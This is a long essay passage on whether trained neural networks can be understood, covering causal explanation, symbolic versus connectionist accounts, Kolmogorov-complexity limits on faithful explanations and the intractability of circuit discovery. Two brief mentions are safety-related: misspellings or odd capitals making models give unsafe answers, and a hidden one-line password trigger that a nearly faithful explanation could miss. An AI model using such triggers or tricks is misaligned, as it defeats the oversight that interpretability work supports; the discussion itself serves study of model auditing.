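The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. Questions of association are about what people can infer from one observation about another. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running should expect rain on 20% of such days, because a running sprinkler suggests the dry season.

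Intervention questions are about what happens if someone changes something. If the neighbour turns the sprinkler on every day, whatever the season, it will rain on 70 of the 200 days, or 35%. In the graph, her action removes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, so the sprinkler no longer carries information about the weather. Without knowing which way the arrows ran, she could not have worked this out from the totals, because they are also consistent with sprinklers keeping the rain away.

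Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Yesterday the sprinkler ran, no rain fell and the pavement was wet. To find out whether it would have been wet with the sprinkler off, the neighbour keeps what she knows about yesterday (no rain), sets the sprinkler to 0 and computes max(0, 0) = 0, so the pavement would have been dry. If she had instead asked how often the pavement would be wet if the sprinkler were always kept off, the answer would have been 35% of days.

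James Woodward defines explanation in terms of interventions. In his view, an explanation shows how the result would have been different if someone had changed its causes, and it must rest on a relation that still holds under at least some such changes. The sprinkler explains yesterday's wet pavement because turning the sprinkler off would have left the pavement dry. The wet pavement was also slippery, but the slipperiness does not explain the wetness, because scattering sand would have made the pavement less slippery without making it any drier.

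Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of explanation. An engineer can rerun a network with one activation changed, which nobody can do with yesterday's weather, and can therefore answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels exactly.

The process by which a network computes a prediction is causal, and researchers can explain it causally even if the prediction rests on a mere correlation. A common complaint about networks concerns what they have learned about the world, not this process. De Felice and colleagues, following Pearl, call standard networks purely "associative" because what they learn reflects correlations in the data and not causes in the world. For example, a network that uses both smoking and coughing to predict lung cancer might mislead someone into thinking that cough medicine lowers the risk.

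A network's weights and arithmetic already form a complete and correct causal model of it, with one variable for every activation. But this model has far too many variables for anyone to use, so a causal form is not enough for understanding. People need a causal model with few enough variables to reason about, and researchers have a formal test for whether such a smaller model is true of a network. *Compressing Graphs* similarly proposes that, in general, what people understand has the form of a graph they can compress.

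### What the labels contribute

The graph of the wet pavement looks easy to understand, perhaps largely because of its labels, as John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. The mathematics of a causal model never uses the words "rain" and "sprinkler". With other labels, the same type of graph could describe how the season affects someone's exercise and bedroom temperature, and how these affect sleep. If the labels were random strings, every calculation would give the same result, but readers would no longer know what the model was about.

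Wentworth thinks interpretability means connecting the variables inside a system to things outside it. Researchers make such a connection when they find a unit in a network that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else. Writing "tree" beside a variable in a causal graph is not enough, because the variable might not track trees. He thinks people are no better at checking this for a causal graph than for a neural network, and that with a causal graph they are more tempted to think they have already done it.

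Designers can decide what their labels refer to. An engineer can connect the variable "rain" to a rain gauge and the variable "sprinkler" to a switch on the valve, and the labels then record how she built the system. But training gives the units in the middle of a neural network whatever roles they have, so researchers must discover those roles.

The reply is correct about small systems but weakens as systems grow. In long programs, variables often stop matching their names, which causes many ordinary bugs. A hand-built graph with five variables also cannot do what a language model does. A reviewer of Wentworth's post points out that a causal model with comparable abilities would probably have billions of unlabelled nodes, inferred from data by software. The same reviewer thinks Wentworth's title goes too far, because the number of parts matters as well. If two models solve the same problem,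 one with 5 unlabelled parameters and the other with 5,000, people will understand the smaller one more easily.

Wentworth's argument also leaves out what people can learn from a graph without labels. Suppose the season, rain, sprinkler and pavement are renamed A, B, C and D. A reader can still work out that setting C to 1 makes D equal to 1 whatever B is, and that changing D has no effect on A. She understands how the model works, though without the original labels she cannot use it to decide whether to take an umbrella.

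Researchers can find some of a network's missing labels by studying the network. They know what the inputs are because people supplied them. In the counting network, they can try all four input combinations and find that h2 means "both inputs are on". Labels found this way may even be more trustworthy than labels a designer wrote down and never checked. But nobody can try every input to a large model, so a label such as "tree" is a hypothesis that later inputs may refute.

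### Symbols that combine

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must consist of symbols, just as sentences consist of words. They were attacking connectionism, the theory that the mind works like a neural network.

Their argument begins with two facts about people. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", a property called systematicity. People can also understand and produce an unlimited number of new sentences, which is called productivity. If thoughts consist of symbols and rules for combining them, both facts are easy to explain, since the same symbols and rules yield both sentences. A network without symbols might be able to represent one of the two situations but not the other.

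*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. Either a network lacks these abilities and is therefore a bad model of the mind, or it has them because its units carry out a symbolic program. In the second case, they thought, the symbolic program would be the real theory of the mind and the network only its hardware.

This choice was unwelcome to psychologists who hoped to do without symbols, but it is encouraging for people who want to explain trained networks. If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, any network that reasons systematically contains a symbolic program, and researchers who recovered it could read it as they read other programs, though it might be very long.

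Paul Smolensky took a different view in the same year. He accepted that people can describe a network in symbols but thought such descriptions are only approximately true. The exact laws apply to the activations of units, most of which do not stand for anything with a name. He compared symbolic descriptions to Newton's mechanics, which works very well for large objects although quantum mechanics is more accurate.

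Smolensky describes a network that represents a cup of coffee as a pattern of activations over properties such as "hot liquid" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves a pattern for coffee, but only for coffee as it occurs in a cup. The same subtraction for a can of coffee would leave a different pattern, because the coffee in a can is dry. The network therefore has no single pattern for "coffee", only a family of similar patterns. An explanation that uses the symbol "coffee" will work only when the differences between these patterns do not matter.

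Freeborn gives a simple example of an approximate symbolic description. He used a short formula to define a landscape with a central peak, some ripples and a crater, then trained a small network on 262,144 points to reproduce it. The network builds its version by joining many flat pieces. The formula accurately describes what the network is approximating, and a person who knows it can predict the network's output quite well. But the formula doesn't describe the flat pieces, so it cannot explain the network's small errors.

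If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a systematic network has an exact symbolic explanation. Smolensky's view instead leaves people with either a short explanation that has exceptions or an exact one that does not use familiar symbols. The short explanation may meet de Regt's standard for understanding, since it lets people reason without exact calculation, and it increases understanding by Wilkenfeld's definition. It will not be enough for someone who needs to know what a model does in rare cases.

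Modern neural networks are much more capable than those of 1988. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that these networks now show systematicity and productivity to a degree comparable with people. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Later models can write a poem in the style of Shakespeare that proves there are infinitely many primes. They are not fully systematic, since misspellings or odd capital letters can make them give unsafe answers that they would otherwise refuse to give. But people are not fully systematic either, and both people and language models judge the logic of an argument partly by whether its conclusion sounds true. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues instead that neural networks still lack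 human-like systematicity.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that both sides of the old dispute were partly right. Symbols describe the problem a network solves, because people train it on language, mathematics and computer code, which are symbolic systems. But the network may solve that problem by a method that isn't symbolic. If so, a symbolic account would explain the task, in Marr's terms, but not the algorithm, which is what people usually mean when they ask how a model reached its answer.

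Correct outputs cannot show which algorithm a network uses, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. Griffiths and colleagues describe a set of components that helps a language model complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect the name that occurs twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary". This resembles a symbolic rule that would work for any two names, but small changes in the sentence's grammar can break the mechanism. The symbolic description seems approximately true, at least in this case, as Smolensky expected.

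### Understanding without causes or without symbols

People who want a symbolic and causal account of networks often assume that humans cannot understand anything in another form. If this is false, people might be able to understand some networks that have no symbolic causal account that is both short and accurate.

Geometry gives a clear example of understanding without causes. The sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A person can check many cases by arithmetic without seeing why this is true, but she can see why by drawing dots. If she draws one dot and adds 3 around its corner, she has a 2 by 2 square. Adding 5 more along two adjacent sides makes a 3 by 3 square, and each later odd number is exactly the number of dots needed to complete the next square. Nothing here causes anything else, and no intervention could change the sum.

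Some facts about neural networks have explanations of this kind. For example, Minsky and Papert's proof about the corners of a square explains why a single unit never learns the counting network's function. Without the proof, that failure would look like bad luck in training. Geometric understanding is less clearly an exception to the claim about symbols. The drawing of the dots is not a string of symbols, but algebra gives the same result, since n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1. Many people find the drawing easier to grasp, so at least the best form for human understanding is not always symbolic.

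Statistical physics shows that people can understand a system without following the causes of its individual parts. If 100 molecules move freely in a box, the left half will usually hold between 40 and 60 of them. With 10^22 molecules, about as many as in half a litre of air, the share in the left half is usually within one part in ten billion of one half. Physicists can therefore predict, without tracking each molecule, that halving the volume at a constant temperature will double the pressure, because molecules will hit the walls twice as often.

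Physicists explain the behavior of a gas with variables such as pressure and temperature, which belong to no single molecule. They write this explanation in symbols, and it is causal, since anyone can intervene by pushing in a piston. It is a strong counterexample to the idea that billions of interacting parts must be unintelligible, but it may not carry over to trained networks. Averages work for a gas because its molecules are alike and move almost independently. The weights of a trained network differ in ways that matter, and averaging them would lose most of what the network has learned. Statistical laws may therefore explain how large networks behave in general better than they explain why one network gave a particular answer.

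Practised skill is the hardest case. A radiologist can see a tumour in an x-ray that a layperson would miss, and may not be able to say exactly how. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, Stuart argues that such skill is itself a form of understanding. He excludes abilities like good eyesight, which lets people see more detail without understanding more. The radiologist's skill counts because she learned it through deliberate effort and can control how she uses it. Stuart also cites a four-year study of ecologists, who often developed skills before anyone had put the corresponding methods into words.

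Other philosophers disagree. Linda Zagzebski thinks people who understand something can give reasons. Some hatchery workers know whether a chick is male or female without being able to say how they can tell. But it would be odd to say that someone understood the American Civil War and could not explain anything about it.

If Stuart is right, an engineer could understand a network partly by working with it. After years of looking at activations, she might recognise that a model was about to make a certain kind of mistake, as a radiologist recognises a tumour. She might even anticipate the effects of interventions, which would meet an important part of de Regt's standard. A symbolic causal account would then be one of several ways to understand a network.

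For many purposes, this kind of skill would be less useful than an explanation. The engineer could warn her colleagues about a mistake but could not tell them which steps led to it, so they would have to rely on her track record. She could pass the skill on only by training others, and she might have to start again with each new AI model.

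## The argument that a capable model has no short and faithful explanation

People who want more than a practised eye for a model's mistakes need an explanation short enough to take in. The most ambitious argument for the limit view is that no such explanation of a capable model exists. It has four premises:

1. Capable models work in a complicated world, much of which has no short description.
2. A model that performs well in that world must contain much of its complexity.
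3. A faithful explanation must contain whatever complexity the model contains.
4. People can understand only what has a compact description.

If all four are true, every explanation of a capable model is either unfaithful or too long for people to understand. This would hold for every possible representation, including those nobody has tried, so the argument could support the limit view more strongly than any list of failed methods.

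### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made this argument informally. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly compact way to evaluate a Go position, although people have long tried to distil the game into instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good play are "heavy tailed", meaning that whichever few rules a player has learned, the rest would still improve her play a great deal. They estimate that there are about 10^1600 reasonably probable games, so a rule that excluded half of them would still leave about 10^1599.7.

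They think the everyday world is no easier to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from a general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know facts like these about each, so a system that could do everything people do should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

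By contrast, the code that trains such systems is short and well understood. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise researchers to study how networks learn rather than what they have learned. They also suggest a demanding test for any description of a trained network. Engineers should be able to use the description to write an equally good network without training one. In 2019, nobody could do this for image recognition or Go.

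Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 weights, a figure now mainly of historical interest. A person could read that many weights in about 28 hours, at one per second. But they stress that nobody understood the compressed networks either, so length cannot have been the only obstacle.

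Later research has shown that networks can be much simpler than they look. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) cites several compression methods which indicate that a network's true complexity is often far lower than its number of weights suggests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes the Densing Law, a trend in which the capability that developers fit into each weight doubles about every 3.5 months. However, these results concern smaller networks, and making a network smaller does not by itself explain how it works.

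Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers might look for a proof that trained networks are incomprehensible, but did not claim to have one. They wrote that compactness has been necessary for understanding "at least so far".

### Kolmogorov complexity

A proof needs a measure of complexity that does not depend on how someone describes an object. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program computes them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small.

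Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter.

Kolmogorov complexity depends only slightly on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if someone adds a translator, and the translator's length is the same for every program. This result is called the invariance theorem. A more serious problem is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program for something shows that its complexity is at most that program's length, but usually doesn't rule out a shorter one. The file of a model's weights therefore gives only an upper limit on the model's complexity,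 and the true figure may be much lower.

The complexity of a function is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this definition to prove that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must give a different output for some input. The proof follows almost directly from the definition, because an explanation that always gave the same outputs would be a shorter program for the same function. The theorem also holds for the small counting network, whose shortest description is about one sentence, so supporting the limit view also requires showing that a capable model's shortest description is long.

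### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) try to show that a capable model has no short and faithful explanation by connecting the length of an explanation to the complexity of the world. They use conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. If y is the sentence x written backwards, C(y | x) is small however long x is.

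They measure a model's performance by its log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. A model that gives it a probability of 1/8 has a log-perplexity of 3 bits, and a model that is certain of it has a log-perplexity of 0. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output, as precisely as anyone likes. The theorem is:

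E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[b × |e|] + small terms ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

E is the average over inputs X and correct outputs Y, |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, and b is the number of bits per character (7 for plain English text). The small terms are a logarithm of the explanation's length and a constant that is the same for all models.

The proof turns an explanation into a program. The explanation gives the model's probabilities, and a standard coding method uses these to assign every possible output a code, with shorter codes for more likely outputs. The length of the correct output's code, in bits, is about equal to the model's log-perplexity. A computer can print the correct output from the explanation and this code, so the two together cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that prints it.

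Suppose the correct answer to a question has a complexity of 10,000 bits. Leaving out the small terms, the theorem gives these minimum lengths for a completely faithful explanation of how three models respond to the question:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 9,500 bits | 500 bits, or about 70 characters |
| Good | 2,000 bits | 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters |
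| Perfect | 0 bits | 10,000 bits, or about 1,430 characters |

As the model improves, its explanation has to carry more of the complexity. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The model works in an environment where the right outputs are complex.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and do not otherwise define interpretability. This assumption is enough to prove impossibility, because an explanation that is too long fails whatever else interpretability requires. They answer the objection that people can understand a long text if it is repetitive by noting that such a text has a short equivalent, which the theorem would also rule out.

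### How long the explanation of one answer must be

The perfect model in the table needs an explanation of only 1,430 characters, which is less than a page. An answer's complexity can never be much greater than its length, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. A 300-word answer has about 1,700 characters, or roughly 12,000 bits. The theorem therefore cannot require an explanation much longer than the answer, and anyone who has time to read the answer has time to read an explanation of that length.

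The constant weakens the result further. It is at least as large as the program that interprets explanations, and a program that interpreted them as a person does would need to contain a great deal of knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording cite research suggesting that people store more than a megabyte (over 8 million bits) of information about their own language. 12,000 bits is negligible by comparison, so for a reader with ordinary knowledge the theorem may imply nothing about a single answer.

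Outputs can also be complex merely because they are random. If someone asks for the results of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the best model gives every sequence the same probability. Its log-perplexity is 1,000 bits, about the same as the complexity of a typical sequence, yet "every sequence is equally likely" is enough to explain the model. Many requests to a chatbot are partly like this. A request for a poem, for example, has many good answers.

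Suzuki and Wang recognise this problem and prove that complexity can be high without randomness. Their example has only one input and one correct output, a long string that no shorter program can produce. A model that always produces the string has a log-perplexity of zero, so its explanation must be about as long as the string. The theorem is therefore strong when an answer is fixed but cannot be derived from anything simpler. A capable model can produce such an answer only if someone supplies it or the model has stored it.

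They also point out that the theorem applies to a network's internal workings if "output" includes all its activations. There may be billions of these, so the shortest explanation could be extremely long. But that explanation would have to reproduce every activation, and the argument from unsurveyability failed to show that people need to know every step.

### From one answer to a whole model

Suzuki and Wang extend their result to whole models by noting that a single explanation covering every input must be at least about as long as the longest explanation for any one input. This adds little, because the theorem still never requires an explanation longer than the longest answer.

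Applying the coding argument to many answers at once gives a stronger result. Shaw and colleagues do this with minimum description length, the method behind Wilkenfeld's account of understanding. They add the length of a model's description to the length of any extra information someone would need to recover the correct outputs from a list of inputs. The total cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces all those outputs from the inputs. If the answers are unrelated facts, their complexities add up, so a model that gives all of them reliably must have a long description.

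Li's figures show how long a faithful explanation would be. The year an institution was founded is a typical fact that nobody can derive from other facts. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so the fact contains about 9 bits. A million such facts contain 9 million bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading nonstop at an average speed would read about 4 billion bits a year, so reading a million founding years would take about 20 hours. The reader could not remember them, though. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits, equivalent to only about 26,000 founding years.

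Large models can store far more than this. According to research that Li cites, a network can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a network with a trillion weights could hold 2 to 4 trillion bits, which would take 500 to 1,000 years to read.

The limit view is therefore right about one kind of explanation, because no person could take in a description, in any form, of a large, knowledgeable model that was complete for every input. Suzuki and Wang admit that nobody can compute how complex a real environment is, and that its great complexity is a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible for stored facts, because so many of them do not follow from one another.

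### Explanations that leave something out

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given purpose, which their theorem does not rule out. Another option is to replace the model with a simpler one that people can explain, if they can accept worse performance. The theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful ones to later work.

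Rao considers approximate explanations and defines two ways to measure their error. The expected error is the average disagreement between the explanation and the model over the inputs that people are likely to use. The worst-case error is the largest disagreement on any input. Suppose an explanation is wrong about a chatbot's behaviour on one request in a million. Its expected error is tiny, but if the chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, the explanation will be wrong on 100 of them. Those errors may not matter to a teacher who wants to know how the chatbot marks essays, but they matter a great deal to someone checking that it never helps with a serious crime.

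The rare behaviour can be simple. A rule such as "if the request contains this password, ignore all other instructions" takes one line to state, yet could be missing from an explanation that is almost always right. Shortening an explanation by leaving things out can therefore remove something important.

Rao also proves that even approximate explanations can be very long. For functions whose output changes no faster than some fixed rate as the input changes, he shows that the length of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A table covering every combination of ten values per input has 100 entries for two inputs and 10^784 for a small image with 784 pixels. But this is the worst case, and some functions of this type have short explanations. For example, a function that averages the 784 pixels can be explained in one short sentence.

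The premise that a faithful explanation must contain all of a model's complexity is true only if the explanation must cover everything the model does. Explanations that cover only some inputs can be much shorter, as Rao also proves. An engineer may be able to explain accurately how a model responds to the kind of request that worries her, even if she can't explain how it responds to most others. A collection of such explanations would grow with the number of topics, so nobody could learn them all, but people could look up the ones they needed.

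### Facts in a telephone directory

The telephone directory of a large city has no short description, because no rule gives a person's number from her name. But anyone can understand how it works in a minute. The names are in alphabetical order, and each number is next to its name. A person who knows this can find any number. She can also predict the effect of an intervention. Changing a digit beside one name will make callers reach the wrong person but will not affect the other entries.

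The directory is a counterexample to the premise that people can understand only what has a compact description. Its content can't be compressed, but people who ask how it works want to know its mechanism, which is simple. If stored facts made up most of a language model's complexity, people might likewise understand how the model finds and uses them without learning them all.

Lillicrap and Kording similarly separate compact principles from incompressible data, but their principles are those of training, and they treat everything in the trained network as data. The directory suggests that the trained network itself may contain principles that people can learn separately from its facts.

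Some experiments support this division. Li tested language models with 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, excluding any whose answers a model could work out by a rule. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. They improved by 0.0013 a month, about a tenth of what Li would expect if factual recall followed the Densing Law. He concludes that skills such as reasoning and following instructions can be compressed but facts cannot. Li wrote the paper alone at a company, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on it heavily.

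*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar result by another method. It describes networks that pass each input through the same layers several times, and so do more computation without having more weights. The researchers trained these networks and ordinary ones on invented biographies. The extra passes did not increase the number of facts a network could store, but they did help on tasks that required manipulating stored facts. So facts and skill depend at least partly on different resources.

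Studies that Li cites found that certain layers of a network retrieve facts like a memory in which one pattern of activations calls up another, and that researchers can locate and edit particular facts there. This knowledge is like knowing where entries are in a directory and how to change them.

The comparison with a directory may fail for a model's skills. A directory's mechanism is simple because its entries do not affect one another. In Go, the value of a move in one corner can depend on stones across the whole board. If skilled play consists of a very large number of interacting rules, those rules are part of the mechanism and cannot be set aside as data. Li divides a network's weights into three groups, for facts, procedures and language, but the division is theoretical, and he does not identify which weights belong to which group. A defender of the limit view can therefore accept the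 argument about directories and still claim that a capable model's mechanism is itself too long to explain.

### What success on new inputs implies

A model's success on inputs it was not trained on is evidence against this claim. There are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and a table of their sums would take about 11 million bits. If a network trains on 10,000 of these pairs and then adds the other 990,000 correctly, it cannot have stored their sums. It must be using some regularity in addition, and the method children learn at school shows that one such regularity can be described in a paragraph.

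Shaw and colleagues state that, in general, any regularity useful for predicting data is also useful for compressing it. Networks can memorise random labels, so good performance on the training examples doesn't prove that a network has found any structure. Good performance on new examples shows that it has found some, and that its behaviour has a much shorter description than a list of every input and output.

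A description much shorter than a list of a model's inputs and outputs may still be too long for a person to learn. For a network that classifies images, the list would have more entries than anyone could write down, and a description 10^200 times shorter could still be far too long. Generalisation shows that some compressible structure exists, but not that people could learn all of it.

A network may also compute a simple function in a complicated way. Shaw and colleagues built a simple network by hand for an algorithmic task. It generalised well and scored better than the alternatives on their measure of complexity, but standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find a solution that simple. If training leaves a network in a more complicated state, there may be a short and accurate account of what the network does but only a long account of how it does it.

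### Short descriptions that take too long to use

Go is a poor example of high Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can play it perfectly by examining every possible continuation and choosing a move that leads to the best result it can force. The program would take far too long to run in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time.

The same is true of some networks that play Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned only by playing against itself. If its training had been fully repeatable, a program containing the rules of Go, the training code and the starting point for its random numbers could have produced exactly the same weights. Lillicrap and Kording say that the code for such systems fills a few computer screens. The trained network would therefore be simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but the program that produces it does not help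 anyone see why the network plays one move rather than another.

So the most famous example of a game without compact rules supports the premise that a capable model may have no description that is both short and quick enough for people to use, but not the premise that such a model must contain a lot of incompressible information. Suzuki and Wang say that their theorem ignores running time, and suggest this as a subject for further work.

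*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes dividing the information in data into a random part and a structural part, called epiplexity, with both defined for an observer with limited computing power. Such an observer can find more structure in the data than there is in the process that generated them. In some cellular automata, for example, a few rules for switching squares on and off produce gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Someone who could carry out any computation instantly would need only the rules to predict what the grid will do, but anyone else can predict it better by also learning about gliders.

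A description of a Go network in terms like these would be longer than its training code but far more useful to a player. Nobody has proved that it would have to be too long for people to learn. Go players have long looked for compact rules without much success, either because none exist or because they are very hard to find.

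## How hard it is to find an explanation that exists

Even if a short explanation of a Go network exists, it may be hard to find. For example, anyone can check in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the two factors of 8,633 takes longer. For suitably chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, no published method would find the factors on today's computers in a useful time. Checking an explanation can also be hard, because it may cover more inputs than anyone could try. The bounds on explanation length measure neither difficulty.

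### Searching for a circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a circuit, a part of a network that can produce one behaviour by itself. In the counting network, h1 alone is a circuit for the three cases where at most one input is on. If an engineer removes h2 by fixing it at 0, the output is still right in those cases but wrong when both inputs are on.

The simplest way to find the smallest circuit is to test every possible one. Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so a network with 40 components has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, subsets. At 1,000 tests a second, the search would take roughly 35 years. A computer a million times faster would finish in 18 minutes, but with 60 components the search would take it over 36 years.

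A better method might skip most of these tests, and complexity theory is the study of when that is possible. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

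In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied this theory to networks made of layers of simple units. Such layers also form part of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete, though a researcher can check a candidate quickly by running it on that input. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a harder class, and under standard assumptions even checking a candidate is intractable.

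Several related searches are also intractable, including the search for a small set of units whose removal would change the network's answer. Restricting them to shallow networks or small circuits does not generally make these searches tractable. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already proved a similar result for abstract models of biological networks in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*. They concluded that the problem would stay hard even if many other obstacles to understanding a network disappeared.

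### Circuits that are good enough

Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for many of these problems, no fast method can guarantee even a nearly smallest circuit, whether that means within a fixed number of units of the smallest or within whatever percentage of it a researcher chooses. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method, including one that is always fast and very likely to be right. They leave to future work circuits whose outputs only nearly match the network's, which might be easier to find.

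Software can do some useful searches quickly. It can find units that respond strongly to every picture in one set, such as trees, and weakly to every picture in another. It can also find a circuit that works on a given input, together with one unit that the circuit needs. The whole network produces the behaviour and an empty network does not, so if software removes units one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break the behaviour. To find such a removal, the software tests the network with half the units removed, then keeps halving the range that must contain a break. For a million units, this takes about 20 tests.

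The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary units. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how a more careful search can also fail. The paper's example is a network with six components and two inputs, x1 and x2. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are on, and its output always equals x2.

| Component | When it is on |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 is on |
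| v2 and v3 | x1 is on |
| v4 and v5 | exactly one input is on |
| v6 | never |

A search that removes one component at a time could stop at v1, v2 and v3, because removing any one of them changes some outputs. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is enough alone. The pair v2 and v4 is also enough, and neither can be removed, although the pair is twice as large as the smallest circuit. Someone who found v1 would say that the network copies x2, while someone who found v2 and v4 would say that it works out x2 from x1 and a signal for "exactly one". Both circuits are faithful, so finding one does not show that it is the only explanation.

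Adolfi and colleagues use this distinction to explain why automated circuit discovery has had mixed results. A method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 removes a component whenever doing so barely changes the model's behaviour. The method is fast, so it probably cannot solve the hard problems, but it can find circuits with some parts that matter. That would explain why it produces useful results, and why some of its circuits contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

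### Explaining one decision

People affected by a model's decision usually ask which facts about their case produced it, not which units did. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The editor explains that the paper had more than 10 pages and type smaller than 11 points, and that the software would have rejected any such paper. If the software considers 100 yes-or-no features, the other 98 can combine in about 3 × 10^29 ways. The explanation is false if the software would accept even one paper with both faults, and there may be no quick way to confirm that it would accept none.

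Barceló and colleagues compared how hard such questions are for three kinds of model: a decision diagram (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), a single unit, and a network with several layers. In the table, "fast" means tractable, "hard" means about as hard as an NP-complete problem, and "harder" means computer scientists believe it is harder still.

| Question | Decision diagram | Single unit | Layered network |
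|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder |
| Does a proposed set of features guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| How many inputs with certain features would the model accept? | Fast | Harder | Harder |

Every question is hardest, or tied for hardest, to answer for layered networks, which fits the common opinion that they are the least interpretable of the three kinds of model. But finding the smallest set of features is hard even for a flowchart, which people can follow with a finger. So a question about a model can be intractable even when the model is easy to understand. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

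### Worst cases and trained networks

All these results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete and P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every possible network, but a method could still be fast on every network that anyone trains. Barceló and colleagues prove some of their results by building networks that carry out arbitrary logical formulas, so that answering a question about the network means solving a logic problem. Engineers don't normally train networks to carry out such formulas.

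Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, for example because many circuits do the same job. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is fairly weak, because poor methods would fail in the same ways even on networks with a helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that researchers can translate some of the NP-complete problems into a standard logic problem that existing software often solves well in practice.

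So the theorems are a good reason not to expect a fast method with a guarantee for every network, but a much weaker reason to expect failure on a particular language model. They also take the units as given. Describing the network in other terms creates a different search problem, which may be easier.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, gives a different reason for pessimism, based on what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes at least as much work as carrying out all million steps. Adding the whole numbers from one to a billion is reducible, because a formula gives the total at once.

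Wolfram trained very simple systems, some of them similar to cellular automata, by making random changes one at a time. The systems learned their tasks, but pictures of their inner workings looked very complicated. He concludes that training finds some complicated process that happens to do the job, rather than building a mechanism step by step as an engineer would. This is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available. Wolfram therefore thinks people should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of a trained network, and that forcing networks to be understandable would take away much of their power.

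Wolfram's evidence is suggestive at best, because a process that looks complicated may still have a shortcut, and he says only that he expects the processes in his systems to be irreducible. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further, as its title indicates, but still grants that researchers can gain "local causal understanding" of a model.
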